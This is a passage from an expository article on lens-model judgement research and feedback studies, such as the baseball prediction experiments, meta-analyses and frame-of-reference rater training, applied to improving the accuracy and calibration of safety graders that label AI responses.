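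| *R*<sub>e</sub>, predictability | How well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth | Some teams win many close games by luck |
| *R*<sub>s</sub>, consistency | How closely the judgements follow a weighted sum of the cues | The student gives different predictions for similar teams |
| *C* | Whether the two linear models leave out the same things | The student has no useful knowledge beyond the three cues |

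In the lens model, the cake case from earlier has two cues, the apology and the instructions. The true label depends entirely on the instructions and the grader's label entirely on the apology, so *R*<sub>e</sub> and *R*<sub>s</sub> are both 1 and the second half of the equation is zero. Achievement was 0.58, so *G* must also be 0.58. The grader is perfectly consistent, and all of its error comes from using the wrong rule.

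*R*<sub>s</sub> is usually called consistency, but it also falls if the judge combines the cues in some way other than adding them up, or uses a cue that the researcher didn't measure. An LLM that always gives the same verdict on the same response could therefore still have a low *R*<sub>s</sub>. If the unmeasured cue helps predict the outcome, *C* will rise, which makes up for some of the lost achievement.

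*G* can also overstate how good a judge is. If two uncorrelated cues on the same scale have true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a student who swaps the weights still has a *G* of 0.72, because both formulas give higher predictions when both cues are high. John Castellan showed in a 1992 paper, which Holzworth summarises, that values of *G* often cluster towards the high end, and he advised caution in interpreting them.

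### What a better rule and better consistency would add

For a worked example, we can use *G* = 0.81, *R*<sub>e</sub> = 0.79, *R*<sub>s</sub> = 0.80 and *C* = 0.05. These are the averages that Karelaia and Hogarth calculated from decades of lens model studies.

*r*<sub>a</sub> = 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.613 × 0.600 = 0.512 + 0.018 = 0.53

The actual average achievement in those studies was 0.55. The small difference is unsurprising, since multiplying averages doesn't give the average of the products.

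| Change to the judge | Achievement | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | |
| Perfect weights (*G* = 1) | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Perfect consistency (*R*<sub>s</sub> = 1) | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0.79 | 0.26 |

So this judge loses about as much by applying the rule inconsistently as by having the wrong rule. Because the terms multiply, fixing both is worth slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. The row for perfect consistency also shows the result of replacing the judge with the regression formula fitted to the judge's own predictions, because the formula has the same wrong weights but applies them consistently.

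With both problems fixed, achievement can rise only to 0.79, the predictability of the truth. Feedback to the judge can't change that limit, which depends on the task and the cues. The only other way to improve achievement is to increase *C*. An increase from 0.05 to 0.20 would add about 0.055, but the judge would need to know something useful that isn't in the weighted sum.

Feedback in the form of task information gives the judge the true weights, so it should raise *G*. It may also raise *R*<sub>s</sub>, since a judge with an explicit formula can follow it consistently.

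A student may learn from cognitive information that she is giving weight to fielding errors when she means to ignore them. She can then correct herself, but this raises *G* only if ignoring them is right. Functional validity information is *r*<sub>a</sub> or a similar measure, and its value could be the same for a student who applies a bad rule consistently and one who applies a good rule carelessly.

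Outcome feedback gives judges the data they need to work out the weights, but they have to do the regression in their heads. It can also mislead them. When *R*<sub>e</sub> is 0.79, the best possible formula still leaves 38% of the variance in wins unexplained, so even a student with perfect weights will often be told that she was wrong. If she adjusts her rule each time, both *G* and *R*<sub>s</sub> will fall. That would explain a 1973 result in Holzworth's bibliography. Hammond, Summers and Deane gave 30 undergraduates either the answer after every case, information about the task, or both, and found that outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and hindered it.

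### Faces, circles and school grades

An experiment from the following year tested both forms of outcome feedback against information about the cues. In *Effect of Lens-Model and Outcome Feedback in a Social Judgment Analogue* (1974), 96 people sorted drawings of human-like figures into categories. The figures differed in four facial features, and a linear function of those features determined the correct category. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four kinds of feedback:

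- "right" or "wrong" after each figure
- the correct category of each figure
- the value of each facial cue for each figure
- the linear function that connected the cues with the categories

People who received "lens" feedback, meaning information about the cues or the rule, judged more accurately than people who received outcome feedback. They also learned more about the task (higher *G*) and applied what they knew more consistently (higher *R*<sub>s</sub>).

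This result compares lens feedback with outcome feedback, so it doesn't show whether hearing the correct category is better than hearing "right" or "wrong". If there were only two categories, the two messages would carry the same information. Lens feedback also covers two different kinds of help, the linear function and the cue values. The function is pure task information. The cue values make the faces easier to read but don't reveal which features count. For an automated grader, the cue values would be like a note listing "contains an apology, contains working instructions", and the function would be like the rubric's sentence on which of these matters.

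Other early experiments, all in Holzworth's bibliography, mixed kinds of feedback in a similar way. In 1965 Todd and Hammond asked 72 undergraduates to estimate a number from the size of a circle, the position of a line across it and the position of a pointer on its edge. Students did better when they could compare the weights they gave these cues with the true weights than when they saw the correct number each time. Seeing the correct number as well as the weights was no better than seeing the weights alone. But since students saw their own weights and the true ones together, we can't tell which set helped.

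Newton, also in 1965, came closer to an answer. His subjects predicted students' grade averages from four cues. In five of the six conditions, they learned their achievement score along with different amounts of information about the weights. Accuracy improved significantly in the three conditions that included the true weights.

In 1973 Nystedt and Magnusson asked 12 undergraduates to judge the academic achievement of 30 others from five test results. Telling the judges how well each test predicted achievement helped substantially. Also showing them the weights they had given each test and how well their judgements tracked the truth made no further difference. Steinmann's 1974 experiment had a similar result. Four students received only correct answers, four received statistics about the task, and eight received statistics about both the task and their own performance. Both groups that received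 statistics improved in knowledge and consistency compared with the group that saw only the answers. The groups in these two experiments were tiny, so they are weak evidence that seeing one's own weights adds no benefit.

Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed this literature in 1989 and concluded that cognitive feedback in the broad sense, which covers all three kinds of information, improves judgement. Task information appeared to be responsible for the improvement, not cognitive information. But a review can compare only the combinations that earlier researchers had tried, on different tasks and with different people. Testing the conclusion properly required randomly assigning people to each component on a single task.

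### Predicting baseball wins

That was the purpose of the experiment that Balzer and colleagues published in 1992. They asked 133 undergraduates to predict the number of wins for major league baseball teams. The students came back a week later, received whatever feedback their group was due, and did the task again. There were five groups:

| Group | True weights | Own weights | How well judgements tracked the truth | Better than no feedback? |
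|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cognitive information | No | Yes | No | No |
| Task and cognitive information | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No feedback | No | No | No | |

Every group that received task information did significantly better than the group without feedback, but students who saw only their own weights did not. Supplementing task information with cognitive information, or with both other kinds of information, brought no further improvement.

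The design deals with several problems in the older studies. The group without feedback also did the task twice, so practice alone cannot explain why the others did better. Balzer and colleagues measured achievement, which ignores constant errors, and also the accuracy of the predictions. Task information improved both.

The negative findings are less certain than the positive one. With about 27 of the 133 students in each of the five groups, a simple comparison between groups is uncertain by roughly half a standard deviation either way, though using each student's first-session scores would narrow this somewhat. The experiment is good evidence that task information works, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit from cognitive information. We also can't use it to rank all the kinds of feedback an evaluator might consider, because no group received outcome feedback and none received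 functional validity information by itself.

The students also rated how understandable and helpful their feedback was, and the ratings didn't differ between groups. Students who saw only their own weights apparently found them about as helpful as the others found the true weights, although seeing their own weights had no detectable effect on their predictions. Asking graders which form of feedback they prefer may therefore not show which form improves their grading.

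Two years later, Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 undergraduates and the same task, procedure and measures. They combined the four feedback combinations from 1992 with two display formats (text and numbers, or graphs) and two levels of explanation (the usual amount, or more). This made 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions, with about 20 students in each.

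Students again improved only with task information. The format and the extra explanation had little effect, alone or combined with the kind of feedback. So the advantage of task information didn't come from how the first experiment had displayed it, and the problem for students who saw only their own weights wasn't that they misunderstood a badly presented table.

The replication had about 81 students for each combination of components, which made it more precise than the original. A comparison between two combinations is uncertain by about 0.3 standard deviations. However, all 16 conditions included some feedback, so the comparison with no feedback still depends on the 1992 experiment. Largely the same team ran the replication, using the same baseball task, so it doesn't show how far the result extends to other judgements.

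### Does the result carry over to other judges and tasks?

The baseball experiments support telling people the true rule to improve their judgments, but the students had only a few cues, the researchers already knew the rule, and the second attempt came soon after the feedback. Each of these conditions could affect whether working out the true rule and giving it to a grader would help.

The week's delay came between the students' first predictions and the feedback. They made their second set of predictions after receiving the feedback in the same session, so the experiment shows that people can use the true weights immediately after learning them, but not that they will remember them. This hardly matters for an automated grader, because the rule is in the prompt every time the model grades a response. A human grader, however, may return to the old habit within days of reading the rule.

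A 1990 study by Wigton and colleagues, listed in Holzworth's bibliography, examined feedback over a longer period and with more experienced judges. Eleven experienced physicians estimated the probability that simulated patients with sore throats would have a positive throat culture. They attended a lecture and then had computer feedback sessions one, three and six months later. Over the six months, their estimates became better calibrated and closer to the statistical model's. Twelve second-year medical students showed similar results. This suggests that the benefit isn't limited to undergraduates doing an unfamiliar task, but 11 physicians is a very small sample, and because the sessions were repeated, the study doesn't show how long the effect of a single session lasts.

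An earlier experiment by the same group shows why people can be slow to learn from outcome feedback. In 1984 Wigton, Patil and Hoellerich had students diagnose simulated cases, with feedback either on how they had weighted the clinical findings or only on the outcome. Students given feedback on their weighting improved much faster. Those who saw only outcomes partly corrected the weights of the most important findings but barely changed the weights of the lesser ones. If the same is true of safety graders, they might learn the main rule from case-by-case corrections but handle the less common warning signs much as before.

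Experts may also be less willing to use a rule they are given. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (again in Holzworth's bibliography) gave undergraduates a decision rule that would have been right 70% of the time, but many abandoned it. Those who were warned against abandoning it did best. Those paid for correct answers did worse than those who weren't, partly because they changed strategy more often after a mistake. In a second experiment, people who had some expertise, or thought they did, used the rule less and performed worse. An evaluator who gives task information to experienced human graders therefore needs to check that they are following it. Telling them that even the best rule will sometimes fail probably won't be enough, since students told that 70% was about the best people could do performed as badly as those encouraged to beat the rule.

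The most awkward result for task information comes from a much larger experiment. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), 972 students predicted whether an arrow would point left or right. The two cues were the shape on the screen (a square or a triangle) and the direction of the bars that formed it (vertical or horizontal). Everyone made 300 predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. Every 10 or 20 trials, some students also received a message with the true weights of the cues, the weights they had used themselves, both sets, or their percentage of correct answers.

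None of the messages reliably improved accuracy. In one task, the shape was useless and the bars had a correlation of 0.64 with the arrow. In the last 100 trials, students with outcome feedback alone were right 73.6% of the time. Groups that also saw the true weights, but not their own, scored between 73.4% and 75.1%, depending on whether the messages covered the latest trials, all trials so far, or both. Groups that saw both sets of weights scored between 70.4% and 75.0%. In the other task, both cues were useful, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.60. Students with outcome feedback alone scored 71.1%, groups that also saw only the true weights scored 67.4% to 70.1%, and groups that saw both sets scored 65.6% to 70.5%.

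Castellan's abstract goes further and describes a decline in performance with every kind of message except the percentage correct. The decline was mainly in how decisively students responded to particular combinations of cues, especially early in the experiment, but the proportion of correct answers didn't differ systematically between the kinds of message.

The students could have done better by learning from the weights, but they mostly didn't learn from them. Always following the bars would have been right about 82% of the time in the first task and 80% in the second.

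One likely reason is that the weights didn't show the students how to choose. If the answer is a number, such as a team's wins, a cue with a smaller weight should still change the prediction a little. But in both of these tasks the students chose between left and right, and the best policy was to always follow the stronger cue and ignore the other. A student who sees weights of 0.36 and 0.60 may well think she should sometimes follow the weaker cue. Castellan similarly pointed out that the messages in the second task kept reminding students that both cues were useful.

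Each message also stayed on the screen for only five seconds, and some groups saw weights calculated from just the last 10 or 20 trials. A correlation from 20 trials has a standard error of about 0.2, so a useless cue could easily appear useful. Everyone saw the correct answer on every trial, so the experiment tested what the weights added to outcome feedback, whereas the baseball students had to rely on the weights.

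A safety grader who must choose between "refused" and "helped" is in some ways more like these students than like the ones predicting baseball results. Telling such a grader that instructions have a weight of 0.60 and apologies have a weight of 0.36 might not help at all. The version of task information in the cake case avoids this problem by turning the statistics into a rule that a response with instructions counts as helping, even if it also includes an apology. Castellan also cites work by Hammond in which graphs and verbal descriptions helped people learn a curved relationship but correlations did not. The format made little difference in the baseball replication, perhaps because plain weights adequately describe a linear rule.

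In all of these experiments, the researcher also knew the rule. An evaluator normally has to estimate it from expert-labelled cases. With 50 such cases, three uncorrelated cues and an *R*<sub>e</sub> of 0.79, each estimated weight is uncertain by about ±0.18, enough to put two cues with similar weights in the wrong order. Confidently telling a grader the wrong weights could do more harm than telling it nothing.

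People also can't estimate a weight for a cue that isn't on the list. In two studies from 1988 that Holzworth describes, Klayman had 36 college students learn to predict the behaviour of a computer display that depended on four to six cues, several of which he hadn't pointed out to them. The students discovered the missing cues through outcome feedback, and did so more effectively when they could design their own experiments. When nobody yet knows what to look for in a new kind of harm, a safety team may have to start the same way, by collecting cases that the grader got wrong and changing one feature at a time to see which ones matter.

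## Feedback across five decades of judgement studies

Results differed between experiments. True weights helped students predict baseball wins but did little for Castellan's students watching an arrow, and some of the older studies had fewer than 20 participants. A meta-analysis can show whether there is a general pattern by statistically combining the results of many studies. Karelaia and Hogarth concluded from their meta-analysis of lens model studies that information about the task is the most effective form of feedback, though their data support this less firmly than their wording suggests.

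The meta-analysis exists in two versions. The working paper of February 2007 covers 259 task environments from 78 papers, and the 2008 journal article by Karelaia and Hogarth covers 249 environments from 86 papers. An environment is one version of a task in one experimental setting, so a single paper can contribute several. All the figures below come from the working paper, as do the averages in the worked example of the lens model equation.

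### How the studies were chosen and coded

Karelaia and Hogarth found about 200 published and unpublished works by searching databases, following up key articles and asking leading researchers. They excluded studies that had no data on the truth, studies that analysed only the averaged judgements of a group, and research on conflict resolution, in which the "correct" answer for one person is another person's judgement. The remaining 78 works had complete or nearly complete lens model statistics. They date from 1954 to 2006, and half appeared before 1984.

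The last exclusion matters for safety grading because the ground truth there is often an expert's label, which is another person's judgement. It removed some of the studies closest to the situation of a grader learning to match an expert.

The average environment had 19 people making 88 judgements each, and there were almost 320,000 judgements in total. But few papers reported results for individuals, so the analysis uses one set of averages per environment, or 259 data points at most. Where a paper gave no value for *C*, the part of achievement that the linear formulas leave out, Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero.

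They coded feedback as none, outcome feedback, cognitive feedback (the judge's own weights), task information (the true weights) or other. Because all outcome feedback was in one category, the results cannot show whether giving judges the correct answer works better than telling them only "right" or "wrong". They had no separate category for functional validity information.

### Gains over about a hundred trials

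Of the 186 environments in which people did the task over several blocks of trials, 163 had statistics for the first and last blocks. Achievement rose by 0.18 over an average of 103 trials, and linear cognitive ability, the product of matching (*G*) and consistency (*R*<sub>s</sub>), rose by 0.20. Linear cognitive ability leaves out how predictable the task is, so it allows a fairer comparison between people predicting largely random outcomes and people predicting regular ones.

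Many of the 163 environments had incomplete statistics, so the averages cover 131 environments for *G* × *R*<sub>s</sub> and 138 for achievement. The table shows the gains in *G* × *R*<sub>s</sub> for each kind of feedback. The last column, calculated from the others, gives each gain as a share of the distance from the starting level to a perfect score of 1.

| Feedback | Environments | Starting level | Gain | Share of possible gain |
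|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 55% |
| Outcome feedback | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 36% |
| Cognitive feedback | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 48% |
| Task information | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 54% |
| Other | 4 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 20% |

Groups given task information gained the most, 0.35 against 0.28 with no feedback, but they also started lowest and had more room to improve. As a share of the possible gain, the two are practically equal, and the groups without feedback finished higher, at about 0.77 against 0.70. Achievement followed the same pattern, rising by 0.29 from 0.23 with task information and by 0.26 from 0.33 without feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth advise caution in comparing the gains because the starting levels differ.

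The gain without feedback is surprising, because people who are never told the correct answers can become more consistent but have no obvious way to learn better weights for the cues. If *G* stayed the same, *R*<sub>s</sub> would have to rise by 57% to produce this gain, for example from 0.60 to 0.94. Perhaps some of these people inferred from the cues' names which ones should matter. With only ten environments, a few unusual studies could also explain the gain.

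The categories also overlap. The counts in the table add up to 150, although there were only 131 environments, because some groups received more than one kind of feedback. The excess of 19 equals the number of environments with task information, and in the achievement data both numbers are 33. These totals would result if every group that received task information also received exactly one other kind, though other combinations could produce them too. Either way, the average for task information partly reflects the other feedback given with it.

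### What remains after adjusting for the starting level

To separate these influences, Karelaia and Hogarth used regressions to predict each environment's gain from its starting level, the kinds of feedback present, the numbers of cues and trials, the participants' expertise and several other features of the task. They fitted three versions of the model for each measure to see which results depended on the method.

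Task information increased *G* × *R*<sub>s</sub> by 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant in all three models. Neither outcome feedback nor cognitive feedback had a significant effect in any of them. The reported test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.04, so an estimate of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.18.

Task information did not significantly predict achievement in any of the three models. So the working paper's regressions support the claim that task information improves people's weights and consistency, but they do not directly support the claim that it makes their judgements more accurate.

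It could still affect accuracy. If *C* is zero, achievement equals *R*<sub>e</sub> × *G* × *R*<sub>s</sub>, and the average *R*<sub>e</sub> in the learning environments was 0.82. A gain of 0.10 in *G* × *R*<sub>s</sub> should then raise achievement by about 0.08. With a standard error of 0.04, an effect that size would reach significance only about half the time. The paper reports only the significant coefficients, so readers can't tell whether the estimate for achievement was closer to 0.08 or to zero. The baseball experiment, which randomly assigned feedback to students, is better evidence that task information can improve achievement.

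The significance tests are also too lenient. They treat the environments as independent random draws, which Karelaia and Hogarth call "patently a false assumption", and the two ask readers to take the tests as rough guides. The average paper contributed more than three environments, often with the same task and laboratory, so the regressions on 91 environments (98 for achievement) have fewer independent observations than that. The weakest of the three results for task information had a *t*-statistic of 2.07, just above the usual threshold, and might not be significant after correcting for this.

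In the abstract of the journal article, Karelaia and Hogarth again call information about the task the most effective form of feedback, but they do not say by which measure. The journal version has a different set of studies, so citing it for the gains of 0.18 and 0.20 would be a mistake. The mistake is easy to make because Universitat Pompeu Fabra's repository lists the working paper's abstract with the journal's citation.

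### Tasks and people that learn more

A low starting level predicted larger gains in every model, for both measures. This is partly because there is more to learn, and partly because an unusually bad first block tends to be followed by a more typical one even without any learning.

People also improved more when they had to work out the cue values themselves, as a safety grader does when it looks for an apology or for working instructions in a long response. *G* × *R*<sub>s</sub> rose by 0.47 in the 13 environments where they did this, compared with 0.17 in the 118 where the experimenter supplied the values. But the first group started at 0.08 and the second at 0.56, so the lower starting level may again explain much of the difference. The advantage remained significant in some of the regressions.

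Experts seemed to improve less than novices, though this result too depended on the model. They were not more accurate to begin with. Average achievement was 0.49 in the 27 environments with experts and 0.56 in the 200 with novices, but the difference was not significant. After adjusting for how predictable the tasks were, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their rules more consistently but didn't have better rules. An evaluation team that hires specialists as graders should therefore still measure their accuracy rather than infer it from their consistency.

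A more doubtful finding is that learning depends on redundancy, or correlation among the cues. Where redundancy was high, *G* × *R*<sub>s</sub> averaged 0.83 at the end of learning studies and 0.46 in studies that gave no opportunity to learn. Where the cues were unrelated, the figures were 0.73 and 0.72, and Karelaia and Hogarth infer that no learning took place. But this compares different studies rather than the same people before and after. Of the 155 learning environments, 86 had unrelated cues. If people learned nothing in those 86, they would have had to improve by about 0.45 in the other 69 to produce the overall average improvement of 0.20. More likely, people learned in both kinds of environment, and the studies without learning trials used easier tasks when the cues were unrelated.

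### When outcome feedback helps

Outcome feedback is the easiest kind to give because it requires only the answer to each case. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier work by Doherty and colleagues in which outcome feedback helped people with simple tasks, such as those with two cues. With two cues and a predictable answer, a person can remember the recent cases, notice which cue changed when the answer changed, and find the rule. Each additional cue adds another possible explanation for a mistake.

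Noise makes this harder, which may be why outcome feedback hindered the students in Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973). Suppose a grader has to predict from the office assistant's response whether the user deleted the cake recipe. Half of the responses contain working instructions. Users who get instructions delete the recipe 80% of the time, and the others do so 10% of the time. The best rule, predicting a deletion only when the response contains working instructions, is right in 85% of cases.

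In the first case, the response has an apology followed by instructions. The grader predicts a deletion, but the user's phone rings and he forgets about the recipe. The grader is told that it was wrong, blames the apology, and from then on predicts a deletion only when a response has instructions and no apology. If 60% of the responses with instructions also contain an apology, and the apology doesn't affect what users do, the grader's accuracy drops from 85% to 67%. The next case will probably confirm the new rule, since it is still right about two-thirds of the time.

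The sound rule has an 85% chance of being right on each case, so it has only a 20% chance of getting through ten cases without a mistake (0.85<sup>10</sup>). A grader that changes its rule after every mistake will therefore abandon the best one within ten cases about 80% of the time. Berndt Brehmer argued in a 1980 paper, *In one word: Not from experience*, that people tend to behave like this. In his account, they look for rules without exceptions and have trouble accepting that a good rule can fail by chance.

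The problem is using the outcomes one at a time. After 100 cases, someone who kept a tally would have about 30 responses with both instructions and an apology, 24 of them followed by deletion, and about 20 with instructions alone, 16 of them followed by deletion. The deletion rate is 80% in both groups, so the apology can be ignored. The tally turns outcome feedback alone into task information. An evaluator with a few hundred expert labels can do this calculation once and give graders the result, instead of sending them the labels one by one and hoping they reach the same conclusion.

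Noise can't be the whole explanation. Adelman (1981), in *The influence of formal, substantive, and contextual task properties*, compared outcome feedback with cognitive feedback under three conditions, which differed in how well the task's content indicated its real structure. People can guess from a label such as "runs scored", but not from "cue A", that more is better before they see any results. When the content gave no such indication, people reached higher achievement with cognitive feedback, even if the cues predicted the answer perfectly. So outcome feedback can be weaker even without noise, because working out the rule from examples is difficult. "Cognitive feedback" in studies of this period often included the true weights, so the result doesn't show that seeing their own weights is what helped people.

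The averages in the meta-analysis are also evidence against a strong version of the argument about noise. If unlucky outcomes regularly drove people away from good rules, their weights should match the true ones less well in unpredictable tasks. Across the environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, predictability had a correlation of −0.01 with *G* and 0.08 with *R*<sub>s</sub>. People were clearly more consistent in more predictable tasks only in field studies (a correlation of 0.52). These correlations mix tasks with and without outcome feedback, so some harm could go undetected, but it is evidently not large and universal.

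In the meta-analysis, people who received outcome feedback improved by 0.17 on *G* × *R*<sub>s</sub>. The regressions showed no benefit beyond what the starting level and the task would predict, but at most ten environments without feedback were available for comparison, so the meta-analysis does not show that outcome feedback is useless. Experiments that compare outcome feedback directly with task information on the same task provide stronger evidence against it.

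### Feedback on performance in general

Psychologists have also studied feedback on schoolwork, physical skills and jobs. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis of this research by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, covered 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 66th percentile. But in more than a third of cases, performance was worse with feedback than without it.

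Small studies inevitably produce some negative results by chance. Each effect size was based on an average of about 39 observations. If the true effect were 0.41 everywhere, about 10% of two-group comparisons with that many observations in total would come out negative. More than a third of the effect sizes were negative, far more than chance would explain, so some feedback must have done harm.

Kluger and DeNisi propose in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* that feedback affects performance by changing what people attend to. They distinguish three levels of attention: the details of how to do the task, the motivation to do it, and matters beyond the task, including the self. The more feedback draws attention away from the task and towards the self, the less it helps. For example, telling a human grader "You missed the instructions in the third sentence" keeps their attention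 on the response, while "You are the least accurate grader on the team" may make them think about their reputation or their job.

This fits the advantage of task information, which describes the cues rather than the judge. A simpler reason it works, however, is that it tells people the rule they would otherwise have to discover. Task information may not even count as feedback in the sense of the 1996 meta-analysis. *Feedback Interventions*, a later article by Kluger and DeNisi, defines feedback as giving people information about their performance on a task. A grader's accuracy score meets this definition, but a list of the true weights contains no information about how the grader did. The finding that a third of interventions backfire is therefore mainly a warning about accuracy scores and verdicts on individual cases.

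Kluger and DeNisi also called the theory preliminary, and found that the effects of feedback varied with features of the task that researchers still understood poorly. The theory concerns human attention, and neither meta-analysis covers automated graders, so this research gives no reason to expect a language model to grade worse after a harsh accuracy report.

Better performance while feedback continues may reflect extra effort instead of learning. Researchers can test this by stopping the feedback and seeing whether the improvement lasts. Johnson (1990), in *The Effects of Outcome and Process Feedback on Performance*, did this with 54 students operating a simulation of the Space Shuttle's robot arm. Half received feedback on the outcome and half on how they had carried out the task. They received it after each of the first four attempts, and the sixth and last attempt was a test without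 feedback. Johnson's abstract reports that process feedback helped while the students were acquiring the skill but mentions no benefit on the final test. The reported benefit may be slightly overstated, because she excluded three students from the process group for not following instructions and none from the outcome group for that reason.

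## Human raters shown the true scores

Managers who score employees' work do much the same job as human safety graders. They watch what someone does, compare it with a written standard and choose a score, and two managers often choose different scores for the same work. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tried to reduce these differences with frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard. Raters learn the rule and see the correct scores for practice cases, so the training combines task information with outcome feedback.

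Most research on this training is about rating job performance, and in related experiments raters judged works of art and search results. None of these raters graded an AI model, so applying the findings to safety graders is an inference.

### How frame-of-reference training works

Before the course, experts watch recordings of people at work and agree on a score for each. Psychologists call these "true scores" or "target scores", but they are expert labels like those behind many safety evaluations, and the experts can be wrong. The training usually has five steps:

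1. The trainer defines each dimension that the raters will score, such as sensitivity or problem analysis.
2. The trainer describes what poor, average and outstanding performance look like on each dimension.
3. The raters watch a practice case and score it.
4. The trainer reveals the experts' scores and points out the behaviour that justifies them.
5. The group discusses the differences, and may then go through another practice case.

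Suppose we train four people to score the cake response from 1 to 5 for how much it helps the user delete the recipe. Two give it a 1 because of the apology, one gives it a 3 and one gives it a 5. The trainer reveals that the experts chose 5 and reads out the instructions for deleting the file. The two who gave it a 1 now know the correct score and that an apology doesn't lower it.

### Effects on accuracy

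*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) grouped the research by four kinds of training and four outcomes. The kinds of training were frame-of-reference training and training on common rating errors, on the dimensions being rated and on observing behaviour. The outcomes were halo (letting a general impression affect every score), leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy. Separating the outcomes makes sense because raters can learn to be less lenient and still rank people in the wrong order.

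Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated this meta-analysis in *Rater training revisited*, using more than four times as many studies. They concluded that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. The two measures of accuracy that appeared to improve most were behavioural accuracy, which concerns how well raters register what the person did, and Borman's differential accuracy, which correlates a rater's scores with the true scores across the people being rated, one dimension at a time.

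Borman's measure is a form of achievement, so it does not detect constant errors. A safety team that counts how many responses score 4 or more therefore also needs to check whether its trained raters are too strict or too lenient.

The training doesn't always have a detectable effect. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying, and reports no significant effect on the assessment tools. Surgeons may already share a standard for suturing, leaving the course little to add. But with only 47 surgeons, a simple comparison of the two groups is uncertain by nearly 0.6 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also measured agreement and whether the tools distinguished skill levels, but not how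 closely the surgeons matched expert scores.

### Which part of the training helps

The usual course combines definitions, practice and true scores, so comparing trained with untrained raters can't show which of these made the difference. Two experiments separated some of these parts, and their results conflict.

Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy*, randomly assigned 99 students to frame-of-reference training, "cognitive modelling" or no training. Cognitive modelling was the frame-of-reference course with an expert who also thought aloud while scoring. Students in each group had zero, one or three rounds of practice. The next day, everyone scored seven videotaped role plays on three dimensions, using a scale from 1 to 5.

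Untrained raters' scores averaged 0.43 points higher than the experts'. The gap was 0.18 points after frame-of-reference training and 0.20 after cognitive modelling, so hearing an expert think aloud didn't make the scores more accurate. Generous scores cancel out harsh ones in these averages, but training still helped if we ignore the direction of each group's error on each role play. The average error is then 0.45 points without training and 0.25 with frame-of-reference training.

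The benefit came almost entirely from the first four role plays. On those, untrained raters were 0.69 points too generous on average, and frame-of-reference raters were 0.31 points too generous. On the final three, both groups' average error was less than 0.1. Perhaps the untrained raters improved as they went, or the last role plays were easier to score.

More practice didn't help. The average excess was 0.19 points with no practice rounds and 0.31 with either one or three, and these differences weren't significant. The experiment's design weakens this as evidence against feedback. The untrained raters practised without seeing the target scores, and even the trained raters who had no practice rounds had already seen a demonstration video with its target scores and the reasons for them. So for trained raters, the experiment tested whether further rounds add anything to one worked example.

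Cesare and Dickinson also gave raters a checklist and measured how well they noticed specific behaviours. Their measure, *d*′, is the difference between the rates of correct detections and false alarms after converting both to standard normal scores. A rater who guesses gets 0. Frame-of-reference raters scored 1.18, about the same as untrained raters (1.17), while those who had heard an expert think aloud scored 1.37. In this experiment, frame-of-reference training taught people how to score behaviour but didn't help them notice more of it. Across many studies, however, Roch and colleagues found that the training improved behavioural accuracy. If a safety grader stops reading at the apology and misses the instructions that follow, learning how many points those instructions deserve won't help much.

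Three rounds of practice also produced better observation than one (1.36 versus 1.14). With equal group sizes, the average without practice must have been about 1.22, so a single round may have confused people before further rounds helped.

McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) found in an experiment, reported in *Rater training*, that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback on those ratings increased the improvement. The training content raised agreement between raters but made them no more accurate than a carefully designed control group. They argue that earlier studies made the training look better than it was by using weak control groups.

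Perhaps raters need to see some true scores but learn most of what they can from the first few, which would reconcile the two experiments. Cesare and Dickinson's trained raters had all seen at least one set of true scores. But the experiments also used different courses and control groups, and neither experiment's reported results separate the effect of seeing an expert's score from that of hearing the reasons for it. An evaluation team can't yet conclude that the reasons are worth writing, though it seems likely.

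Given McCusker and Hauenstein's finding on agreement, a team that trains its annotators and then reports a higher kappa between them hasn't shown that their labels are any better.

### Confidence and the ability to tell cases apart

A rater can also be right about a response but wrong about how sure to be. This matters when a team sends uncertain cases to an expert, since a rater who is confidently wrong won't pass them on. To measure it, researchers ask for a probability instead of a label and calculate the mean probability score:

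mean probability score = average of (*f* − *d*)²

Here *f* is the stated probability that the event occurs, and *d* is 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If we group the *N* judgements by stated probability, the score splits into three parts:

score = *d̄*(1 − *d̄*) + (1/*N*) Σ *n*<sub>j</sub>(*f*<sub>j</sub> − *d̄*<sub>j</sub>)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*<sub>j</sub>(*d̄*<sub>j</sub> − *d̄*)²

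where *n*<sub>j</sub> is the number of judgements with stated probability *f*<sub>j</sub>, *d̄*<sub>j</sub> is the share of those cases in which the event occurred, and *d̄* is the share over all cases. The rater has no control over the first part. The second measures calibration, and it is zero when events with a stated probability of 80% occur 80% of the time. The third measures discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, and a higher value improves the score.

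In the earlier set of 1,000 responses, 50 are harmful. A grader that gives every response a 5% chance of being harmful has perfect calibration, zero discrimination and a score of 0.0475. A second grader gives 60% to every harmful response and 40% to every harmless one. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its score is 0.16, which is much worse. Treating anything above 50% as harmful would fix the second grader, but no adjustment would make the first one useful.

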